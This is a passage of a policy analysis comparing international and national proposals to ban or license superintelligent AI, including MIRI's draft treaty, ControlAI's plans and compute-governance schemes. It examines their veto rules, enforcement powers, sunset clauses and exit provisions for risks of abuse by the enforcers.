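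The rule against AIs improving AIs has been disputed most for its breadth. *A Narrow Path* limits the rule to "found systems", which developers find through mathematical optimisation rather than write as code. ControlAI told readers that this leaves most innocuous software alone. One reader replied that the rule still covers nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT, because training finds their parameters by optimisation. These claims can both be true, since the rule covers chatbots but not ordinary software such as spreadsheets. On a strict reading, an engineer who asks a chatbot to speed up the training code for a new model could be breaking the law.

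The American version of ControlAI's brief forbids anyone to build or release an AI system "unless a robust safety case cannot be made". Read literally, this would permit only systems that nobody can show to be safe. The British version words the condition correctly. The error does no harm in a campaign document, but it would make a statute hard to enforce.

### Licensing by compute

The regulator in ControlAI's brief would issue three licences.

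| Licence | Who needs it | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers training a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Detailed plans to reduce risk, including procedures for shutting down a system whose risks are unacceptable |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres with more than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | Tracking hardware and checking customers' identities |
| Application | Developers building on a licensed model | Keeping modifications within the safety rules, with automatic approval if capabilities do not rise significantly |

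The automatic approval in the last row is a modest but useful limit on the regulator's power. A firm that uses a licensed model on a customer service page would not have to wait for an official's consent, so the regulator could not punish the firm by delaying its application. The protection depends on who decides whether a capability upgrade is "significant".

These thresholds are much looser than MIRI's. ControlAI's brief requires a developer to have a licence at 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the size at which MIRI's draft bans training altogether. It requires a compute licence at about 100 H100 chips, while MIRI's draft covers chip clusters starting at sixteen. A university department with fifty H100s would therefore have to declare them under MIRI's draft but would not need a compute licence under ControlAI's brief. Fewer people would deal with the regulator in their ordinary work under ControlAI's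 brief, which leaves fewer opportunities for abuse.

Looser thresholds also become outdated sooner. A cluster just below the licensing limit could do about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year at full speed, so it would need more than three years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. But if training methods improve threefold a year, an estimate cited in MIRI's paper, then after one year that smaller run would produce a model about as capable as one that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today. Neither the developer nor the data centre would need a licence. The regulator would have to lower both limits regularly to keep them useful, so someone must have the power to lower them.

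In the brief, an AI Safety Board defines the thresholds and capabilities that require a licence, and it can also order the shutdown of a model or application. A Scientific Advisory Group works closely with the Board and provides expert advice. The Board could lower a threshold and then order a company that had been below the old one to shut down its model. A legislature could reduce this risk and still let the Board adjust thresholds by requiring it to publish the group's advice and by giving existing projects time to apply for a licence after each change.

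The regulator's authority also extends below the thresholds, because the four prohibitions apply to models of every size. If a small research group trained a model with 10²¹ FLOP and used it to design better models, it would need no training licence but could still face punishment. This closes a loophole, since small systems can also be dangerous, but it means the regulator can act even against developers with little computing power.

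### The regulator's powers and their limits

Under *A Narrow Path*, national regulators could stop a training run or an entire project, revoke a licence permanently, have teams fired and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases they could dissolve a company and auction its assets. ControlAI's brief adds the power to delete a developer's AI systems.

Some of these powers have to work quickly, since a large data centre could pass the licensing threshold in little more than a day, long before a court ruled on an illegal run. A mistaken halt does limited harm, because engineers normally save copies of a model during training and can resume from the last one. Dissolving a company is harder to reverse. Once its engineers have left and a competitor has bought its chips at auction, a successful appeal would achieve very little. Dissolution doesn't need to be fast to address the risk from ASI, because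 the regulator can switch off the computers first and leave that decision to a court.

The main limit on these powers is that regulators should have "adequate independence from political decision-making". This protects against some serious abuses. Suppose the owner of an AI company finances an opposition party, and the president asks the regulator to find a problem with the company's licence. A regulator whose head has a fixed term and a secure budget can refuse. Without that protection, the head may be fired for refusing.

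Independence gives less protection against a regulator that misuses its powers on its own initiative. Politicians who cannot direct an agency also cannot easily correct it if it lowers thresholds to expand its staff or favours a company that hires its former officials. Someone else must be able to stop it, usually the courts. ControlAI's brief includes no right of appeal, no provision for court review and no expiry date for the regulator's powers.

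That omission matters more in some countries than in others. In Britain and the United States, courts can usually review a regulator's decisions even when the law that created it doesn't say so, and a prosecutor has to prove a crime in court before anyone goes to prison. A brief for lawmakers there can reasonably assume these protections. But ControlAI wrote this version for every country, including those whose judges follow the government's wishes. In those countries, the same text would give an interior ministry a new way to close companies. The regulator's independence would also be doubtful, a problem that came up in a 2025 exercise testing the plan against Chinese politics.

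*A Narrow Path* envisages that a compute provider or developer can be called upon to shut down a model in an emergency. A reader of the paper worried that companies would hesitate because of the cost, and suggested giving the switch to the regulator while letting companies sue for damages if it used the switch needlessly. This would be a real safeguard, because a company could invoke it without a government's help, a court would decide the case, and the regulator would pay for its mistake. But a regulator facing a claim for billions might hesitate in a genuine emergency. Capping the damages would reduce that risk while still giving officials a reason to check their evidence.

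### GUARD and the problem of a monopoly

Phase 1 is meant to stop the national controls from collapsing when one state cheats. It also includes GUARD, a joint international research unit where states would work together on advanced AI instead of racing each other. A reader of *A Narrow Path* compared the idea to a Manhattan Project for intelligence, with a focus on international stability and a ban on competitors.

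A joint laboratory gives states a reason to join a ban, since members can share in the research. It also offers a way to eventually end the ban, because it could do the work needed to make powerful AI safe. MIRI's draft agreement creates no such laboratory.

The difficulty comes from putting the laboratory and the regulator in one system. For example, a company in South Korea might apply for permission to test a new way of controlling AI systems while GUARD is working on the same problem. If GUARD's scientists advise on the application, they can read a rival's best ideas and then recommend a refusal. They might do this honestly, believing that their own laboratory is the safer place for the work. The company would find it hard to prove otherwise, because the best-qualified experts might all work for GUARD.

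Inspectors could also be more lenient with GUARD than with other developers. If GUARD's own training run exceeded its permitted size, the inspectors would have to report a project that their own member governments were paying for. The United States had a similar problem with its Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics accused it of being too lenient, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave safety regulation to a separate agency. With GUARD the consequences could be worse, because the laboratory might hold the most capable AI in the world. A government that gained control of that AI could use it to break into other states' computers or monitor its own citizens, while the ban kept everyone else from building a comparable defence.

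A monopoly would also give the states running the only permitted laboratory a reason to prolong the ban, since they would lose their advantage once others could build the same systems. Another reader suggested that GUARD raise money by selling shares and paid access to its models. This might win over some investors, but it would make the problem worse, because shareholders would profit from every year that the ban continued.

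Separating the two functions would help. The inspectors could have their own budget and director, and the authority to halt a run at GUARD on the same terms as anywhere else. An independent tribunal could hear complaints from companies as well as governments. GUARD's staff could be barred from seeing outside researchers' applications, although the inspectors would then need to hire their own experts. None of this would stop a powerful member state from seizing the laboratory by force, so the laboratory's location and the security of its models would matter as much as its rules.

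### From the 2023 proposals to the present campaign

The combination of a ban and a shared laboratory has roots in two proposals from 2023. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft treaty that would limit the computation anyone may use to train an AI system. It leaves the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations. In the meantime, states would develop and test emergency plans, open new channels of communication, protect whistleblowers and promise to avoid an arms race. Delaying the agency could help safeguards, because states could settle the limits on its powers after some experience of the treaty, but they might have to do so in a crisis.

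The second proposal was the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, which Scholefield and colleagues cite in their review. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches humans across most tasks.) MAGIC would have been the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would have enforced a moratorium on everyone else. The proposal left the detailed rules for enforcing that moratorium to others. MAGIC and GUARD both raise the question of who would police a laboratory with no legal competitors.

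ControlAI's later campaign, the Direct Institutional Plan (DIP), puts more weight on national laws. ControlAI wants countries to restrict ASI at home first and then build enough agreement and pressure for a treaty. Its *Designing the DIP* presents the plan as an application of the principles in *A Narrow Path* and criticises existing plans as incomplete, secretive, slow and undemocratic. Citizens and organisations can take part by contacting lawmakers, officials and the media.

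The first national laws would probably become models for the treaty, so a country that included safeguards such as court review and a narrow mandate could influence many others. But a company in one of those first countries would have no international body to turn to if its regulator treated it unfairly. Governments could also misuse differences between their laws in trade disputes. For example, one government could protect its own companies by refusing to recognise another's licences and using safety as the excuse.

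Miotti, ControlAI's founder and head, repeated the call for a treaty in June 2026 in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. Miotti (2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If governments came to believe this, most would comply willingly, and the enforcing body would need less power over them. They could still disagree about whether a particular system was dangerous enough to fall under the ban, and a powerful state would find it easiest to bend the rules in such disputes.

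In Canada, ControlAI has asked the government to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligent AI. Supporters include Conservative MPs, a Bloc Québécois MP who signed for his party's members, several senators, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Support from several parties could make a ban easier to pass. It would also give lawmakers in each party a reason to insist on limits on the regulator that would protect them if their opponents controlled it.

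## What other plans offer, and how all of them compare

MIRI's draft bans training runs above a certain size, regardless of what the finished model can do. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025, uses size only to select models for audits. Above a threshold of computation, a developer would face audits of the model itself, its security against theft, and the company's procedures for managing risk, but could otherwise continue.

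### A pause that depends on test results

Under the treaty, AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI, would decide whether a model's development had to stop. In early 2025 Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had such an institute or something like it. China had no official institute, but researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work. The institutes would test a model repeatedly during development, with access to its inner workings. If they found that it posed an unacceptable risk, through loss of control, some other malfunction or malicious use, the member states would have to ensure that development stopped.

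This separates the power to judge from the power to enforce. A testing institute cannot shut a data centre by itself, and a ministry that dislikes a company cannot invoke the treaty without a scientific finding. The separation is weaker than it looks, because the institutes belong to the same governments. Secrecy weakens it further. Scholefield and colleagues report that an institute may be able to run the most revealing tests only on models from its own country, so the institutes would have to accept each other's results. China, for example, would have to trust the American institute's clearance of American models. The system seems more likely to fail through leniency towards a country's own leading companies than through persecution.

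The text is unclear about what happens when the tests are inconclusive. One sentence requires the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. The next orders a pause if the institutes determine that the model does pose such a risk, which puts the burden on the institutes. If testers found that a model answers hard questions about viruses, but could not tell whether it would help a novice make a weapon, the model would have to stop under the first sentence but could continue under the second.

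Such cases would be common because the science of testing is young. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti, in an argument that Scholefield and colleagues discuss, says that a model that can't do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that can is not necessarily dangerous. He would start with the decision a test has to support, then design the test to inform it, for example by running a randomised trial of whether untrained people could make a biological weapon with the model's help. Such tests would also protect developers, because an official who wanted to stop a company for political reasons would need a result that other scientists could check.

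No clause specifies when a pause ends. Presumably it lasts until the institutes change their minds, so the developer would have to bring them better evidence, which they have no deadline to review. The institutes also set the size threshold and can revise it. Earlier proposals put that threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, so the institutes could make their mandate narrow or very wide without amending the treaty.

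Several earlier plans exempt an international laboratory from the limits that bind everyone else, as ControlAI's GUARD would probably require. Scholefield and colleagues reject any such exemption, so their treaty avoids GUARD's conflict of interest.

### Five bodies with different jobs

The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* divides power inside a single international system. States would first sign a short treaty of aims and principles, then add protocols on particular problems, starting with catastrophic risk. That first protocol could set up five bodies. A council of governments would make political decisions, including those on sanctions. A commission of scientists would assess how dangerous different kinds of AI are. An agency would write safety standards, accredit the national bodies that issue licences, and monitor both states and firms. A joint laboratory would build the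 systems too risky for anyone else to build. An adjudicator would settle disputes.

The most promising part of this design is that the commission judges how dangerous a system is, while the council decides how much danger the world should accept. Other plans combine these two questions. Suppose the council sets the limit for global catastrophe at one chance in 10,000 a year, roughly the standard that nuclear plants must meet for severe damage to the reactor core. A council member that wanted to cripple a rival's industry would have to persuade the scientists to raise their estimate or get the limit lowered for every country, including its own, and either would be hard to do quietly.

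Scientific disagreement would leave more room for manipulation. The convention advises regulators to use the most cautious estimate within a reasonable range. If risk estimates for a new system ran from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, regulators would use one in 1,000, and a government could influence policy by getting one pessimistic commissioner appointed. That risk may be worth accepting for the sake of safety, but the rules for appointing commissioners would matter as much as the council's voting rules, and the paper gives neither.

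The adjudicator is the nearest thing to a court in any of these plans. It could apply the protocol's suggested principles, which require restrictions to be proportionate to the risk and to do as little harm as possible to innovation, privacy and liberty. MIRI's draft requires proportionality mainly when a state uses force. Suppose the council decided that only the joint laboratory could run large translation models, and Kenya complained on behalf of a company in Nairobi. The adjudicator might well find the restriction excessive. It would then send its finding and a recommended remedy to the council, which would decide whether to accept a ruling against itself. The council also adopts new legal frameworks that the adjudicator applies, and it can amend the protocol. The arrangement could work well for a dispute between two states in which the council has no stake, but it offers much less protection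 against the council itself.

Timing is another weakness. The protocol that creates the council, the agency and the laboratory has priority over a suggested later protocol to prevent concentrations of power in the control of AI. According to the paper, governments can negotiate several protocols at once. If they don't, the new bodies will have their powers before this safeguard is in place.

The convention, however, deals better than MIRI's draft with restrictions that have outlived their purpose. Its ban on the riskiest tier of AI is conditional, and the commission must keep updating its assessments, so at least one body would be responsible for announcing that a restriction was no longer needed, even if the council could ignore it.

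### A switch for every government

A more radical way to limit an enforcer, drawn from deterrence, is to let other states stop it. The Center for AI Safety promotes a strategy by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. A multi-sovereign proposal of 2026 builds on that threat. An international organisation would gather most of the world's advanced computing into a few monitored sites, far from cities, and develop powerful AI there. Every participating state would be able to monitor and halt this work.

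Enforcement would come in layers. The organisation could cut a violator off from the best models, then from all advanced models, and finally from computing in general, with more votes needed for each step. Separately, a large minority of members, perhaps 30 percent, could switch off computing infrastructure remotely. As a last resort, a state with the necessary weapons could attack the sites on its own. The organisation's executive would serve fixed terms, could be dismissed by a parliamentary body, and could use advanced AI only for a few purposes. The organisation is modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six countries pooled their coal and steel industries after the Second World War.

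The minority switch is a clever safeguard against capture of the institution. In a body of 20 members, six could stop a dangerous project, so anyone wanting to protect it would need 15 members to refuse to shut it down. Small states would gain a power that neither MIRI's draft nor the CIGI convention clearly gives them. But six members could also threaten to turn off the computers unless they got a larger share of computing time. Pooling the world's advanced chips would make that threat very effective.

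The right to attack alone is even more dangerous, because it lets the most mistaken government decide. Suppose that in a tense year each of 20 members has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a harmless project is a bid for ASI. If six must agree, the chance of a mistaken shutdown is about 0.03 percent, assuming the members err independently. The real figure would be higher because allies share intelligence. If any of the 20 may act alone, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Few states have long-range missiles, but if only four members did, the chance would still be about 19 percent. The right also makes members unequal, because all of them can vote on the switch but only the military powers get the final say.

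Under the proposal, monitors would also watch every exchange between AI systems and the outside world. If a lawyer in Lagos used one of the organisation's models to prepare a case against a member government, the monitors would see the work, and that government might too. MIRI's inspectors mostly look at training and hardware, while these monitors would see what people do with AI, which is a very large share of what they do when AI is part of most office work. States would gradually regain computing power as conditions settle, but the plan sets no date.

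### Limits built into the chips

All the safeguards described so far depend on somebody obeying a rule. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" for large training runs, and its few limits on the enforcer are technical. The plan has no court, appeal, expiry date or exit clause, and it calls for regulators to be able to revise thresholds quickly. But some of the hardware it describes would restrain whoever controls that hardware.

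Under model locking, AI chips encrypt a model's parameters during training, and nobody can use the model outside approved machines without a key. Releasing the model could require several parties to agree, so no single government could hand it to a favoured company, even if the treaty's council had been bullied into approving the transfer. But a keyholder could still refuse consent to keep a foreign competitor off the market, much as the United States or China could veto a decision under MIRI's draft. Locking also does not stop the laboratory that trained the model from misusing it internally.

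Two other features would help the people under inspection. Publishing the designs of the monitoring hardware would let engineers from any country check it for hidden functions. A chip that could prove it had stayed within its limits, without revealing the data it had processed, would protect the drug company from the earlier example better than an inspector's promise would. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect such hardware to need several years of research.

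Offline licensing, a simpler mechanism that could arrive sooner, would strengthen the enforcer. It gives each chip a budget of computation, and the owner must ask for more when it runs out. With a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, an H100 at full speed would stop after about twelve days. Renewal might normally be automatic, but the authority could refuse it if the chip had moved to a prohibited country or if new export controls applied. This reverses the usual sunset clause, because the user's permission expires unless it is renewed, while the enforcer's powers continue indefinitely.

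### Three meanings of distributed enforcement

Each of these plans distributes enforcement, but whether that safeguards against abuse of power depends on what exactly is distributed. Someone might, for example, accuse a data centre in the Netherlands of running a secret training project.

If the treaty relies on many national enforcers, Dutch officials investigate and Dutch courts hear any appeal. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty and the first phase of ControlAI's plan mostly work this way. The advantage is that abuse by one government stays within its borders, but this doesn't protect people whose government controls its judges. It also does little to stop a state from sheltering its own companies. A 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and others, which Scholefield and colleagues review, tries to put pressure on such states. An international organisation would certify each country's regulation,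 and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. That gives governments a reason to enforce the rules, and perhaps also a new way to shut out foreign competitors.

An international body can have separate organs, as in the CIGI convention. The agency's inspectors might report on the data centre, the commission assess the danger and the council decide what to do. Several groups would then have to go along with any misuse. This protects the data centre's owner if the groups are really independent, but it does little if the same three governments appoint everyone.

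If several states can each act alone, all of them have to be satisfied that the Dutch data centre is harmless. China's agreement that it is harmless does not help if the United States disagrees and has the means to disable it. This arrangement guards against an enforcer that does nothing or is secretly building ASI itself, but it does not protect the accused.

So the same phrase can describe opposite arrangements. Requiring another body's consent makes abuse harder, while letting another state act without consent makes abuse easier and the ban harder to evade. MIRI's draft does both. Oddly, it requires both the United States and China to agree to a challenge inspection but lets any member use force without the agreement of either.

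### The plans side by side

In the table below, "silent" means that a plan has no provision on the point, not that it rejects one. MIRI published a full treaty text, while the others mostly published outlines, so simply counting silences would make MIRI's plan look better than it is. For instance, only MIRI's draft has detailed rules on leaving the treaty, but those rules are harsh.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. If negotiators copied the shorter plans, which have no such clause, a country that thought the enforcer was abusing its powers might have no lawful way to leave. As the column on expiry shows, some of the plans would lift particular restrictions once AI is safe enough, but none sets a date on which the enforcer's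 powers end unless renewed.

| Plan | Scope of mandate | Who decides | Who enforces | Independent court | Limits on monitoring | Expiry or review | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues | Large training runs, AI chips and research that leads towards ASI | United States and China, by consensus | Inspectors; any member state may use force | No court; complaints go to the Council | 20 challenge inspections a year in each country; inspectors may not remove data | Review every three years; emergency changes lapse after 30 days; no expiry | Twelve months' notice and loss of covered chips |
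| ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* and regulator brief | Four prohibitions at any size; licences for large models and data centres | National regulators at first | National regulators, with international bodies later | Silent | No compute licence below about 100 H100s | Silent; 20 years is a target | Parliaments can repeal national laws; silent on leaving a treaty |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, by Scholefield and colleagues | Models above a compute threshold, civilian or military | AI safety institutes | Member governments | Silent | Silent | Institutes revise the threshold; silent on expiry | Silent |
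| *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* | Four tiers of risk, with a ban on the highest | Council, with advice from the commission and agency | Member states and national licensing bodies, under the agency's guidelines | Adjudicator, which only makes recommendations to the council | Principle of least harm to privacy and liberty | Regular updates of risk levels; silent on expiry | Silent |
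| Multi-sovereign proposal | Most advanced computing, and the uses of AI that runs on it | International executive; a large minority of states can impose a pause | The organisation, groups of states, or one state alone | Silent | None; monitors see all AI contact with the outside world | Gradual return of computing to states, with no date | Silent; a state that keeps its chips risks attack |
| Pause button, by Al Ramiah and colleagues | AI chips, chipmaking and large training runs | National or international regulators | Regulators, export agencies and the chips themselves | Silent | Privacy-preserving checks, once the hardware exists | Experts revise thresholds; silent on expiry | Silent |

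## Whether the decision rules would restrain those who hold power

Of the plans in the table, only MIRI's has decision rules complete enough to test by imagining an abuse, following the articles step by step, and seeing who could stop it. Political scientists have asked similar questions about national constitutions, and their work helps explain why some of the draft's limits are stronger than others.

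### Vetoes, agents and punishment

George Tsebelis introduced veto-player theory in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995). The theory compares political systems by their veto players, the people or bodies whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), Tsebelis argues that change becomes harder as veto players multiply or their aims grow further apart. One of his examples is the European Community, where any government could block a law until ministers began deciding by qualified majority in 1987. The Community then completed its single market within five years. Tsebelis does not call stability good or bad in itself, because whether people welcome it depends on whether they like the status quo.

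In the principal-agent view, governments (the principals) delegate work to an international body (the agent) because it has expertise they lack, but that expertise also makes its work hard for them to check. The agent gains freedom when its principals disagree, because they cannot then give it new instructions. Tsebelis describes something similar in national politics, where bureaucrats and judges may make law themselves if politicians are deadlocked. In MIRI's draft, the agent is the Coalition Technical Body (CTB). Its principals are the United States and China, which form the Executive Council, appoint the CTB's head and pay its regular budget. The other member states are subject to the CTB's decisions but are not its principals.

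Both theories mostly assume that powerful people obey the rules. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, argues that limits on rulers last only when they are self-enforcing, meaning that rulers do better by respecting them than by breaking them. Citizens can make limits self-enforcing if enough of them resist a breach together. But a breach rarely hurts everyone equally, and a ruler can win over some citizens by sharing the gains.

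The same problem arises between states. Suppose the United States wrongly attacks a data centre in Indonesia, and only joint sanctions by Indonesia and India would make it regret this. In invented units, each country loses 1 by imposing sanctions, and if both impose them, each gains 3 because future attacks become less likely. A country that acts alone loses 1 and gains nothing. If *q* is the chance that Indonesia will act, India can expect 3*q* − 1 from joining, so it should join when *q* is above one third. Now suppose the United States offers India chips worth 2.5 units to stay out. India does better to accept even if it is certain Indonesia will act, because joining would bring it a net gain of only 2.

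A written rule can help by settling in advance what counts as a breach, so that each government expects the others to react to one. Clear rules do this best. Everyone would recognise a violation of the draft's ban on annexation, but governments could argue for months about whether an air strike was "proportionate".

### A strike that the attacker helps to judge

Suppose Indonesia belongs to the agreement, and the United States says it had credible evidence of a secret ASI project, but Indonesia says the building housed a weather-forecasting service. Indonesia complains, finds the American explanation unsatisfactory and asks the Council to rule.

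According to MIRI's summary, the Council may serve as a "neutral arbitrator" in disputes, but in a dispute over a strike by the United States, the accused would hold half the seats. A finding that the strike was unnecessary would require consensus, so the United States could block it by withholding consent, and none of the penalties in Article XI could follow. The draft has no recusal rule requiring a member to step aside when the Council judges that member's own conduct.

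The draft's only voting rule that could cover a judgement about a past strike is consensus, which it requires only for "proactive" decisions. A lawyer for Indonesia might point out that such a judgement is not obviously proactive. But even a majority rule would not help, since with two voters a majority requires both.

The United States would also have some control over when the attack ends. It must stop attacking once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased. But each Council member can veto any CTB decision, so if the CTB issues the certification, the United States can apparently block it. Indonesia could still end the attack by verifiably surrendering or destroying its chips, but that would be a heavy loss for a country that has done nothing wrong.

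Other members have promised not to answer a measured Protective Action with sanctions if the action met the draft's conditions. Without a finding, India has to decide for itself whether this promise applies, and it can't be sure that other governments will agree. In the example above, this uncertainty lowers *q*, so a cautious government would probably stay out.

The outcome is different under the earlier version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It. Its fifteen-member council decides such questions by majority. With every member present, eight votes could condemn the strike, and the United States would have one vote and no veto. The two drafts allow force on nearly the same terms, so the attacker's control over the verdict in the later draft comes from its voting rule.

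Consensus also protects the founding members from challenge inspections. These need the Council's approval, so either government can refuse one on its own territory. The other government would then have to rely on routine monitoring of declared sites and on its own spies. If it found credible evidence of a secret ASI project, the draft would still allow it to use force.

### Two governments against everyone else

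Suppose next that the two governments agree to ban research that makes existing AI models cheaper to run. Article VIII currently restricts research into cheaper training, better chips and ways of evading the limits, so the ban would extend it. Indian companies object because they serve customers who can't afford American prices. American and Chinese companies would lose less because they have plenty of chips.

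Under MIRI's draft treaty, the Council sends a proposed amendment to all members with its reasons and must consider their views. But even if India and a hundred other states object, the Council can adopt the amendment, which takes effect at once for every member. India would then have to make sure that its laws punish researchers who continue work the amendment bans. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that rejects an amendment normally remains bound only by the original treaty, but the convention lets a treaty set a different rule, and MIRI's draft appears to do so.

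Douglass North and Barry Weingast studied a similar problem in seventeenth-century England. In an article featured in PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?*, they argue that rules work very differently when a sovereign can easily revise them than when the sovereign cannot change them. The narrow sentence that opens Article VIII limits the CTB and either government acting alone, but not the two governments together, because they can delete it.

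The CTB might be able to widen the research ban without a treaty amendment. Articles III and XIV each list the articles whose details the CTB can change through its ordinary technical procedure. Both lists omit Article VIII, although the earlier draft's lists include it. Yet Article VIII still requires the CTB to revise the research categories through that procedure. If the omission is deliberate, a lasting change to the categories needs the Council's active consent, but if it is a mistake, the CTB can widen the ban unless a Council member objects. Negotiators should settle which is intended, because that determines how closely the CTB must follow the original agreement on research.

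Adding states to the Council would help only if they disagreed with the founders. For example, present policy might be at 4 on a scale of strictness from 0 to 10, with the United States preferring 7 and China 9. If each government accepts any policy closer to its ideal than the present one, the United States would accept anything between 4 and 10, and China anything above 4, so together they could choose any stricter policy. If Britain joined with an ideal of 8, it would also accept anything above 4, and its veto would change nothing. Tsebelis calls such a member "absorbed". If India joined with an ideal of 3, it would accept only policies between 2 and 4, and no stricter policy could pass. Since changing the governance structure requires an amendment, the founders would decide which of these countries to admit, and they would have reason to prefer Britain.

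### An emergency order every thirty days

The Director-General's emergency changes lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them. If she lowered the limit for undeclared chip clusters from sixteen H100s to eight, the Council did nothing, and she reissued the order each time it lapsed, thirteen orders would keep the lower limit in place for a year.

No article expressly forbids a second identical order. The draft does require the Council's approval for a change to "remain in effect" after thirty days, and the better reading is probably that a second identical order just keeps the first change in effect, so it would need that approval. But the Director-General could cite a new intelligence report, or set the limit at seven chips this time, and call it a different change, and no court could settle the dispute.

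Either government could stop the Director-General from repeating an emergency order, since each Council member can veto any CTB decision, which presumably includes these orders. But both might find repeated orders convenient. The drafters apparently intended an order to end after thirty days if the Council stayed silent, but if the Director-General can repeat it, the Council's silence allows it to continue. The two governments could have a stricter limit for a year and tell angry universities that they had never voted for it.

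The earlier draft would have made this harder to hide, though it doesn't forbid repeated orders either. Its council has 24 hours to seek consensus on a proposed change and then must vote. The November draft sets no such deadline.

If the United States lost confidence in the Director-General but China did not, the United States could veto her orders one by one but could not remove her, because recalling her requires consensus. A veto is also useless against delay. If a Chilean university needed the CTB's approval to move its chips to a new building and the CTB never answered, there would be no decision to veto, and Chile has no share in choosing or dismissing the person responsible. Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* that bureaucracies become more independent when the people who can block change are numerous or far apart in their views. The individual vetoes in MIRI's draft limit that independence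 when the CTB acts, but do little when it fails to act.

### One government that refuses to lift the ban

Suppose that by 2050 the agreement has 150 members and researchers have a long record of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. 130 governments, including the United States, want to lift the ban, but China refuses.

The agreement continues unless an amendment ends it, and China blocks the amendment. The review conference can only discuss the question. The CTB might try to raise the training limits until the ban hardly mattered, but China could veto that too. If the United States left in protest, China would be the only founding member still on the Council. Unless other states had joined by then, China's agreement alone would count as consensus, and the draft has no rule for this situation.

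China's veto could save the world if its scientists had found a flaw that everyone else had missed. But China might also use its veto because it enjoyed deciding who can buy advanced chips, or because it wanted a concession on something unrelated, such as tariffs. The more the other states wanted better AI, the more valuable China's consent would be.

Scher and colleagues count this resistance to change as an advantage, writing that consensus makes the agreement "resilient to short-term pressures to relax thresholds or weaken provisions". They also worry that overzealous officials might impose misguided restrictions if nobody checked them. But the draft uses the same rule for tightening and loosening, so neither government can expand the mandate alone, but either can block a later reduction. For example, both governments might agree in 2030 to lower the cluster limit from sixteen chips to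 eight. By 2035, the United States might think this was a mistake, but if China disagrees, the limit stays at eight.

### What happens when they disagree

A sunset clause would reverse the outcome of such a disagreement without changing the voting rule. The table compares a ban that lasts until both governments end it with one that lapses unless both renew it.

| What the two governments want | Lasts until both end it | Lapses unless both renew it |
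|---|---|---|
| Both want to keep the ban | Continues | Continues |
| One wants to keep it, the other to end it | Continues | Ends |
| Both want to end it | Ends | Ends |

If ASI is as dangerous as MIRI believes, the sunset clause would be reckless. Suppose the governments have to renew the ban every five years, and each time there is a 10 percent chance that one of them refuses because of an election or a quarrel over trade. The ban must survive five renewals to last thirty years, so the chance that it lapses early is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent.

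A ban that lasts until both governments agree to end it has a different drawback, which is that it may last too long. Suppose ASI becomes safe to build, and the governments vote on lifting the ban immediately and then every five years. If each government independently has a 50% chance of agreeing at each vote, both will agree one time in four. On average, the ban would end on the fourth vote, fifteen years after it stopped being useful. Better AI might have discovered many medicines in that time.

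If the danger is real, ending the ban too early could kill everyone, which is far worse than the millions of deaths a needless delay might cause. A reader who accepts even a modest chance of extinction should want the basic ban to last until somebody ends it. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible could reasonably prefer a sunset clause.

A sunset clause could cover only the restrictions that the Council adds later. For example, the sixteen-chip limit could last indefinitely, while a reduction to eight would expire after three years unless both governments renewed it. If either refused, the limit would return to sixteen and the ban would survive. This would stop the ratchet, but going back to sixteen chips might be dangerous. If training methods improved threefold a year in spite of the research ban, a given cluster would be 27 times as useful after three years. A government could also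 threaten to block renewal to win something else.

MIRI's summary suggests that ordinary technical changes take effect unless a Council member vetoes them. A stricter definition could therefore take effect because two governments did not object, and one of them could later keep it in force by refusing to relax it. The treaty could avoid this by letting technical changes take effect quickly but requiring the Council to confirm them after a year.

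### Why leaving offers little protection

The right to leave restrains an organisation when the remaining members lose something if a member goes. A bank, for example, has to treat its customers reasonably well because they can take their money elsewhere. MIRI's draft weakens this restraint by requiring a departing state to first give up what it could otherwise take with it.

Suppose Indonesia leaves after the strike on its data centre, and its companies own 10,000 H100s. They would have to surrender or disable chips worth about $310 million at 2025 prices. Replacements would be hard to find, because Article VI bars members by default from selling AI chips to outsiders. Members also need the CTB's authorisation to sell outsiders any other chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better, which includes the main chips in modern phones and laptops. Leaving could therefore affect much more of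 Indonesia's economy than AI.

Any member could still enforce the treaty by attacking Indonesia on credible evidence that it was working towards ASI, but Indonesia could no longer use the complaints procedure, which is open only to members. The two governments on the Council might lose some political support, but they would have fewer complaints to answer.

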